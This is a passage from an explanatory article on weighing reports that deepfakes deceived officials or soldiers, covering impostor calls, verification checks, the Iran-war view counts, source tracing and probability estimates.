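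Neither correction reached everyone. ITPro's *Real-time deepfakes are becoming a serious threat* presents Giffey's call as proof that deepfakes work live, and a 2025 Moscow Times page still describes the Volkov calls as deepfake video. Stars and Stripes was more careful in 2024, writing only that someone had pretended to be Kyiv's mayor. The deepfake explanation may persist partly because being fooled by advanced technology is less embarrassing for victims than being fooled by a man in make-up. That is a reason to ask for evidence whenever only the victim blames AI.

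### Checks that don't require recognising a fake

A deepfake detector would have had no synthetic face to find in the Volkov calls. Asking somebody else works whatever the impostor's method, and it settled the matter in each of these cases:

| Target | First doubt | How the target confirmed it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giffey | A request to send refugees home | Asked the Ukrainian ambassador | During the call |
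| Cardin | Pushy, uncharacteristic questions | Asked the State Department | After ending the call |
| Singapore businessman | A feeling that something was amiss | Asked the real Cabinet secretary | After paying |
| Arup employee | Early suspicions, which he put aside | Asked headquarters | After paying |

The simplest check is to end the conversation and call the person back on a number already saved in the phone, as Seth (2026) advises in *When your voice is no longer proof*. A number supplied by the caller is useless because it may lead back to the impostor. In the Wiles case, the calls did not come from her own number, so calling that number would probably have reached her. If someone may have taken over the person's phone, going through an office switchboard or a colleague is safer.

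An official can check a caller's identity in seconds with a code word agreed beforehand. The caller has to say it, because an official who says it first could reveal it to an impostor. An outsider who overhears a fixed word can also use it later, so a list of questions and replies, each used once, is safer. If each reply is a random three-digit number, an impostor with one guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, however convincing the voice is.

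Two-person approval protects against one person's mistake only if the second person checks separately. Suppose an impostor can convince 20% of the officers who might approve an order. If two must approve it and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be convinced in 4% of attempts. If both watch the same fake video call, the figure could stay close to 20%, so a second signature from somebody on the Arup call might have added no protection.

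All these checks delay genuine instructions, so it makes sense to reserve the slower ones for actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying a large sum or abandoning a position. There seems to be no published trial of how reliably officials follow such rules under pressure.

A rule triggered by unusual requests would not have protected Matulionis, whose caller apparently wanted only a conversation. It is better to verify such calls when someone proposes them. Giffey's office had arranged her call days in advance, and a message to the Ukrainian embassy at that point could have exposed the impostor before the call.

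## How to weigh a report that a deepfake deceived someone

Giffey's office could ask an ambassador whether her caller was real. People who read about a deception afterwards usually can't question anyone involved, but they can work out how much of the story the evidence supports. It helps to go in this order:

1. Identify the target, and decide which of the six steps, from making the clip to changing the outcome, the story claims.
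2. Find the evidence for each step separately.
3. Trace that evidence to whoever first published it.
4. Ask what that source gains if people believe it.
5. Ask what would have happened without the fake.
6. State a confidence for each step.

### Separating the claims

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, videos spread that appeared to show the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln burning at sea. Ward (2026) wrote in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media* that the videos were so convincing that President Trump said he had called his generals to check. This account includes claims about five of the six steps: that somebody made the videos with AI, that they circulated, that they reached Trump, that he could not tell whether they were real, and that he acted in response.

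The last three claims rest on Trump's own statement, which is reasonable evidence because a president has no obvious reason to invent a moment of doubt. The first is less certain. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) reports that AI-generated images of the carrier sinking circulated. But NewsGuard's *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026) lists an old video from June 2025 and a picture from June 2013 that people also used to claim that missiles had hit the ship. Trump may have seen a deepfake, miscaptioned footage or both. His call also doesn't show that the videos were convincing, since a president might check any report of a burning carrier, even if the pictures were crude.

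The action was a phone call to people who could find out the ship's real condition. The false video therefore seems to have reached a president and taken up some of his time, but checking worked, so it would be wrong to report that the deepfake fooled him.

The grade also depends on whom the makers wanted to deceive. If they wanted to persuade the American public that the navy had lost a carrier, Trump's call is no evidence of whether they succeeded.

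### What view counts measure

A common error is to treat the number of views as the number of people who believed what they saw. Several large totals from the Iran war could be misread this way. NewsGuard first counted 21.9 million views, and BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, reported hundreds of millions. *The AI Propaganda War* (2026), by Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells software for detecting fake accounts, gave 145 million. A month into the war, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, had counted over a billion, according to its *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026).

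| Who counted | What they counted | Where | Period in 2026 | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, reported by AFP | Fabricated visuals, including video game clips | X only | 28 February to about 4 March | 21.9 million |
| Cyabra | Over 37,000 posts promoting Iran's account of the war | X, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok | 28 February to 7 March | 145 million |
| BBC Verify | AI-made videos and satellite pictures, with no full list | "Online" | About the first week | Hundreds of millions |
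| ISD | All posts by about 41 accounts | X only | 28 February to 27 March | Over 1 billion |
| NewsGuard, in Marchl and colleagues | 169 false claims, not all involving AI | Not specified | Up to 13 November | Hundreds of millions |

These figures are inconsistent even for X alone, so they can't be read as one audience growing over time. X accounted for 9.8% of Cyabra's total, or about 14 million views in eight days, which is fewer than NewsGuard had counted there in about five. One of the two networks that ISD studied averaged 27.6 million views a day, which would come to about 220 million in eight days, more than 15 times Cyabra's figure for X. Even if that network started slowly, the organisations must have counted very different sets of posts.

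None of them counted people who believed a deepfake. The most viewed post from that network listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The same network's AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv got more than 11 million views while labeled as AI-made. A TikTok account that Cyabra calls a leader of the campaign seems to have left its video generator instructions in its captions, and another account Cyabra gives as an example is named "aitrendfun". ISD thinks the two networks probably inflated their popularity artificially, and concludes that they aimed to amuse people rather than convince them.

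The number of people deceived could be much smaller than the number of views. If half of Cyabra's 145 million views were of AI-made clips, each viewer watched three of them, and a quarter of viewers believed what they saw, about 6 million people would have been deceived. All three assumptions are guesses, but a newspaper that reports 145 million people deceived is assuming that every view was of a fake, by a different person who believed it.

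People also leave out what a total covers when they repeat it. Ground News' *Fake Iran images show AI used as a weapon of ‘public opinion’* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, links the 21.9 million views to "AI-generated videos and doctored images" on "social platforms". It omits that the total included video game clips and covered only X.

DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) reports another large total. The channels used synthetic newsreaders and AI-written scripts to cover the war in Ukraine, and one claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. A viewer may believe a synthetic newsreader's false claim without having seen a fake recording of the event. The total measures the channels' audience and can't be added to the figures for faked missile strikes.

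### Tracing a claim to its first source

Tracing a claim back to its origin shows how many independent sources it has. In August 2026, *How A Fake Iran Nuclear Claim Travelled From India To Netanyahu* (Dwivedi, 2026) traced a false quotation about Iran and nuclear weapons to an X account based in India. Israeli media, Netanyahu, American politicians and Fox News had all spread it before anyone challenged it. A reader who found it in four places still had only one source, as with the newspapers that reported the Chaudhry clip. Netanyahu's use of the quotation shows that it reached him, but doesn't prove that he believed it, because politicians also repeat claims that are useful to them.

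Tracing a report to its source can also show where the wording became stronger. On 15 June 2026, Russian sources published videos of soldiers displaying flags around the Ukrainian town of Kostyantynivka. The Institute for the Study of War thought the videos may have been made with AI. Articles from two news outlets, RBC-Ukraine and The Public (*Russians are using AI to fabricate videos claiming success in Kostiantynivka*), kept that caution in their text, but The Public's headline dropped it. OECD's *Russia Uses AI-Generated Fake Videos to Fabricate Military Success in Kostyantynivka* presents the use of AI as fact.

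The institute's suspicion may well be right, since it later found many more such videos. But the OECD entry also describes the videos as misleading "opposing forces", meaning the Ukrainian troops defending the area, who were better placed than almost anyone to know whether Russia had captured it.

### What incident databases count

The OECD's monitor collects news articles about harm from AI. Software then generates a summary of each incident and an explanation of why it qualifies as harmful. The OECD marks the entries as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat them as its official views. People who cite the database often have an incentive to omit both points, because "according to the OECD" sounds more authoritative.

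In these entries, spreading a deceptive fake can be enough to count as harm. The Kostyantynivka entry counts the videos as harmful to communities because they spread false information and undermined trust, but it identifies no one who believed them. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Spread Disinformation About Ukrainian Military Surrender* (2025) treats the fake surrenders near Pokrovsk similarly. It relies on Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body in a country at war, to identify the campaign. The center is a good source for the existence of the clips, but the entry's description of their aims doesn't show what effect they had.

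The number of entries is also a poor measure of how the problem is growing. Suppose forgers release 100 political deepfakes in each of two years, but journalists cover 10 in the first and 30 in the second. A database built from news articles would show incidents tripling. Databases are useful for finding the original articles, which may contain evidence for the later steps.

### What the source gains

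A source that profits from a claim can still be right, so its interest is a reason to check its method rather than reject its result. Cyabra reported that 19% of the accounts it examined were fake. A high percentage helps the company sell its software, but how often it mislabels real accounts matters more. If its method caught 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flagged 10% of real ones, it would flag 19% of all accounts when only about 11% were fake.

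In the report's conclusion, Cyabra also claims more than its figures support. It attributes all 145 million views to a campaign that used tens of thousands of fake accounts, but it estimates that content from fake accounts had about 18 million "potential views", or 12% of the total. Cyabra again puts the larger number first in a shorter version for its website, *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* (2026).

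Cyabra cites bursts of posts as evidence of coordination, including 1,053 at 07:00 UTC on 5 March, more than five times the hourly average for its 37,000 posts. But news of a missile strike could also make thousands of unconnected people post at once. ISD had better evidence of coordination in its two networks, because at least 80% of their reposts came from other accounts in the same network, but it found no further evidence that either network was state-backed.

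NewsGuard sells access to its list of false claims, so it too gains when the list grows. Some of its findings make the threat look smaller, and these deserve more weight because they work against its interest. Marchl and colleagues report that Iranian state media originated only a handful of the 169 claims, and that Iran produces far less disinformation than Russia or China. Without these findings, readers of *Iran's state media ramps up disinformation campaign as the US-Iran conflict wages* (Lahiri, 2026) might overestimate how much disinformation Iran originates, because the article cites NewsGuard's count of 18 false Iranian claims in the first week of the war, against five in the two weeks before it. Iranian outlets may have spread many false claims that others started, and Lahiri notes that many of the AI-altered images came from outside Iran.

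People who post fakes may care only about views, which can earn them money whether or not anyone is deceived. X pays some users according to how much attention their posts get, and its head of product said that 99% of the accounts spreading AI war videos were trying to exploit these payments. Outsiders can't easily check his figure, because X doesn't publish how many accounts are in the scheme. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher, told BBC Verify that X might pay $8 to $12 per million views by verified users.

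A victim's account can be more reliable on one point than on another. Arup had no reason to invent a humiliating loss, so its confirmation that the money was gone is strong evidence. Its statement that the fraudsters used fake voices and images is a little weaker, because victims may prefer to blame AI.

### Forecasts presented as findings

In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He said this would affect military operations and the country's ability to deter an attack (Defense One, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). His only first-hand example was AI pranks his own staff had played on him. He thought people outside the group probably couldn't have spotted the fakes.

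The pranks are some evidence that current tools can make convincing fakes. They don't show that an enemy has deceived a commander, and Bradley named no such case. In the same speech he described an April operation that rescued an F-15 pilot from behind enemy lines and depended on commanders sharing accurate intelligence quickly.

InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported Bradley's warning that deepfakes could make any data doubtful, but gave the article a stronger headline, "The US military no longer knows what to believe".

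Senior officers may know of secret cases, so their forecasts have some value as evidence. But officers whose job is to prepare for threats would probably make much the same forecasts whether or not a deepfake had already deceived a commander, so the forecasts are very weak evidence that one has. A report that named the commander, the date and the decision affected would be much stronger evidence.

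### What would have happened without the fake

It is usually fairest to compare a deepfake with the best deception available without AI, because a deceiver who lacked AI would probably have tried something else. Russian units had other methods before AI-altered flag videos appeared in June 2026. In January, a Ukrainian military spokesman claimed that one Russian unit was filming a fake advance far from the front and sending the videos to its headquarters, according to RBC-Ukraine. In May, Russian troops stormed empty houses in Kolomyichykha, a village that Russia already held, and Telegram channels presented the footage as the capture of Borova. Militarnyi's *Russian Soldiers Stage “Capture” of Borova Village* (2026) reports that analysts matched the houses to Kolomyichykha.

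Neither trick needed AI. To show that AI mattered, investigators would need a case where the staff rejected a written claim or staged footage and then accepted a deepfake.

Timing can rule out some explanations. In Militarnyi's *Fake Kupiansk*, a Russian soldier claims to be in Kupyansk while walking through a village about 20 kilometres away. Russia's defence minister had already told Putin that the city was under Russian control, so the video can't have caused that report. It could have helped sustain the false belief, but that is a smaller effect and would need separate evidence.

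It also matters whether the person who gave the order was deceived. Oleksandr Bakulin, who commands the Ukrainian corps defending Kostyantynivka, said that Russian commanders had already reported the town's capture and were attacking to make the report true. Bakulin is not a neutral source, but if he is right, those commanders ordered the attack because they knew their claim was false. A journalist who saw the fake videos, the attack and the casualties could then easily conclude, wrongly, that the videos had deceived the commanders into attacking.

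### Stating a confidence

A single confidence for the whole story hides where the doubt lies. Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI video sent a battalion into an ambush. After checking, a reader might estimate each step as follows, assuming in each case that the earlier steps happened:

| Step | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Someone made the clip with AI and it circulated | 95% |
| It reached headquarters | 70% |
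| The staff believed it | 50% |
| They gave an order because of it | 50% |
| The order changed the outcome | 50% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives the whole story about an 8% chance of being true, even though no single step looks unlikely. The reader could reasonably write that the clip is almost certainly fake, that it probably reached headquarters, and that there is little evidence that it caused the ambush.

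Evidence for a late step usually supports the earlier ones too, so an authentic order that cited the video would make much of this multiplication unnecessary.

### What a lack of known cases shows

Nobody seems to have published a confirmed case of an enemy's deepfake making a commander give a disastrous order. How strongly this suggests that it hasn't happened depends on how likely such a case would be to become public.

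Suppose an impostor fools a commander in a private call. The public may never hear of it, because the commander may be ashamed, the army may classify the investigation, and the impostor may want to use the trick again. If such a success had an 80% chance of staying secret, and hearing nothing was almost certain if no deception had succeeded, the likelihood ratio of those two chances would be about 0.8. Hearing nothing would then lower the probability of a successful deception only from 50% to 44%.

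Now suppose a fake public broadcast makes a whole brigade retreat. Thousands of soldiers would know about it, neighbouring units would ask why they had left, and the enemy would probably boast. If the chance of keeping the retreat secret were 5%, the absence of any report would lower the probability that it happened from 50% to about 5%. The percentages are guesses, but the difference between private calls and public clips doesn't depend on their exact values.

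A lack of reported successes is also better evidence against frequent successes than against a single one. If ten private calls had succeeded and each had an independent 80% chance of staying secret, the chance that all ten stayed secret would be only 11%. But the chances are not actually independent, because one army's secrecy rules could hide all ten.

The known cases are a biased sample. Vovan and Lexus publish their successful calls because they want an audience, while an intelligence service that had fooled the same targets might keep quiet for years. Failed fakes are also easier to learn about than successful ones, since targets who recognise a fake can warn others.

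A lack of reports that a deepfake deceived people is weak evidence that none did if nobody has looked. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* states that AI-generated content "did not derail" elections in 2024. That is reasonable if it means that no fake visibly stopped or overturned an election, because millions of people would have noticed. But a fake could still have shifted a few thousand votes, and researchers would have had to survey voters to find out.

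The absence of known cases can't by itself make a successful deception more probable, because it is at least as likely when no deception has succeeded as when one has. It therefore doesn't support the argument some people make that armies are hiding such cases well.

### Six cases graded

The table gives the highest step that public evidence establishes for the target named in brackets. Evidence is "strong" if outsiders can examine it or the victim has confirmed a damaging mistake, and "moderate" if it depends mainly on one official account. The rating applies only to the step shown.

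| Case and target | Highest step established | Quality of evidence | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky surrender video (Ukrainians) | 3. It reached the target | Strong | A soldier or unit that believed it |
| Slovak recording (voters) | 3. It reached the target | Strong | A survey of who believed it and changed their vote |
| Chaudhry clip (newsrooms) | 5. The target acted, by publishing it | Strong | A military or political decision that it changed |
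| Faked Russian captures (Russian headquarters) | 2. The clips circulated | Strong | A headquarters map or order based on a particular clip |
| Rubio impersonation (ministers and politicians) | 3. It reached the target | Moderate | A recipient who believed the messages |
| Arup video call (employee) | 6. The action changed the outcome | Strong | Proof that the written message alone would have failed |
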